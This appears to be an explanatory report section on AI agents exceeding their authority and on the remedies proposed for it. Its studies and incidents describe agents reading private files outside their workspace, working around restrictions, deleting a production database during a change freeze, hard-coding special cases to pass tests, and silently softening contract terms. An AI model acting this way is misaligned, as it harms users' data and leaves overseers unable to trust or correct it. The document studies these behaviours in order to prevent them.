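An agent abstains when it declines to continue because it can't or shouldn't complete the task. This can look like early stopping, but the agent has a good reason to stop. An agent that doesn't abstain when it should may overstep while looking for a way to finish. In one of Zhang, Li and colleagues' runs, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash for a quarterly target that should have been in its workspace. The agent searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file, and ran out of steps without completing the task.

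Anthropic reported the same kind of problem in October 2026. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An instruction not to end a turn early could make this worse if it doesn't say what to do when every permitted route fails. Fable 5.1's prompt allows the model to stop when only the user can provide what it needs.

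The wording of a prompt can determine whether an agent asks a person before giving up. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), agents faced impossible tasks and could choose among seven actions, including escalating to a human, refusing and stopping. Fable usually escalated and then stopped when the prompt left the ending open, but more often stopped without escalating when the prompt told it to stop if the tests were logically flawed. That instruction prevented a bad workaround, but it also prevented a useful request for help. Other agents responded differently.

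*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 model versions on coding tasks with a conflict in the tests. Agents cheated in 64% of 2,640 runs, nearly always by writing a special case into the code to pass the test. Pressure made little difference, with agents cheating in 65% of runs without it, 67% after repeated failures and 61% under a threat of shutdown. Recent Claude models almost never cheated. Opus 5.5 didn't cheat in any of its 60 runs and disclosed the conflict in 97% of them.

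This result is hard to reconcile with the same model's 43% rate of silent overrides in AlShikh's study. A failing test is an obvious obstacle that the model can report, whereas softening a contract clause may seem like part of writing it well. Training may also have targeted cheating on tests more directly than silent overrides, or AlShikh's judge may have been too strict. A researcher could compare these explanations by giving the model business requests that contain an explicit conflict, then checking whether it reports the conflict or silently resolves it.

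### Permission based on reversibility

One remedy is to require approval only for irreversible steps. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 is based on this rule. It directs the user's attention to the mistakes that do the most harm, and an agent can apply it to tasks the developer didn't foresee.

A reversible action can still be unauthorised. Suppose a user asks which emails to archive and the agent archives them. The user can restore them all, but asked only for suggestions. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' experiment, 481 of the 1,315 runs in which the agent overreached came from tasks where the listed action caused no direct harm. A rule based on reversibility alone would probably have allowed many of those actions. Anthropic's version also requires the action to follow from the original request.

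Agents can misjudge what is reversible too. Qu and colleagues describe a request to tidy a folder of five files, one of which was an old backup with the only copy of a company's production credentials. Three of four coding products deleted the backup. Deleting a file is easy to undo if another copy exists, but the agent has to check that one does. Developers can make the rule safer by having the harness take a snapshot first or move deleted files to a recovery folder, but neither measure helps with sent emails or published posts.

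### Limits enforced by software

Developers can instead prevent the agent from taking certain actions. An agent without a colleague's credentials can't open a pull request from her account, however it interprets the user's message. *ClashBench* recommends giving agents only the access they need, setting quotas, and isolating them from other people's work. *Ambient Persuasion* concludes that developers should encode prohibitions as machine-enforced rules, because competing instructions can outweigh a prohibition given in a message.

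Such limits become more important as agents work longer without supervision. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of reported failures, finds that users then have fewer chances to step in before an action takes effect. In one case, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during an explicit freeze on changes. A read-only database connection would have enforced the freeze.

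However, software can't easily tell an authorised use of a tool from an unauthorised one. In the five-file folder, for example, the same delete command can remove either the rubbish or the credentials. Tight restrictions also block legitimate work, and a capable agent may look for a way around them, as Claude did in the incidents Anthropic reported.

*When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) proposes a more flexible limit. An agent can keep pursuing a legitimate goal while its workarounds exceed the authority it received for the original task. Soto would have a system outside the agent decide again whether to permit the work whenever the task materially changes. This could have caught the switch to the colleague's account. But someone has to define a material change. If the definition is too broad, users will face constant requests for approval, and if it is too narrow, the check will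 miss the workaround.

Monitoring can catch some of what these limits miss. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the independent evaluator METR, includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. No agent in the collected incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. But a monitor may report a deletion or an email too late for anyone to undo it.

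### Approvals that users don't read

Both remedies often end with a prompt asking the user for approval, which protects the user only if they read the prompt. When prompts are constant, people may start approving them automatically, which is known as approval fatigue.

In a job with 1,000 tool calls, approving every call at ten seconds each would take nearly three hours. If only irreversible calls needed approval, the user would see about eight prompts, at the 0.8% rate in Anthropic's data, and spend under two minutes on them. It is much more reasonable to expect someone to read eight prompts than 1,000.

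Related studies suggest that even attentive users may be a weak check on agents. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs focused on working out what the agent was doing and noticed fewer of the manipulative features. Supervision also increased their mental load.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, ran a randomised trial with 50 specialists in causal inference. For each of several decisions in a data analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the participant's agent favoured. On the analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most repeated the agent's arguments when they later justified their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

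Neither study measured how often people approve a prompt without reading it, and the participants in the trial weren't making mistakes, since both options were defensible. Still, users are likely to approve a prompt that presents only the agent's case for an action. A prompt would be more helpful if it stated exactly what will change, whether the user can undo it, and which part of the request authorises it. A long explanation of why the step is a good idea could make the user's approval less independent.

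### The model's own judgement

The remaining option is to let the model decide when to proceed, ask or refuse. A model with good judgement could handle cases that a fixed rule would get wrong. For example, it could notice that a feature already exists before building a second one. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that an agent should sometimes override a person's instruction. It discusses guide robots, which shouldn't obey a blind person's command to walk into traffic. The paper adds that an agent's freedom to disobey should match its level of autonomy.

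The main objection is that users can't rely on judgement that varies so much between models and tasks. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' experiment, more reasoning didn't reliably improve that judgement. With higher effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of overreach fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, but Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. A model may also be wrongly confident that its judgement is better than the user's.

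Judgement is much easier to accept when the model discloses it. If some payment terms look risky, the model can draft them as the user asked and put its concern in a separate note, or openly decline to write them. Either way, the user knows about the concern and can decide what to do. If the model softens the terms without telling the user, the user may sign a contract they didn't ask for.
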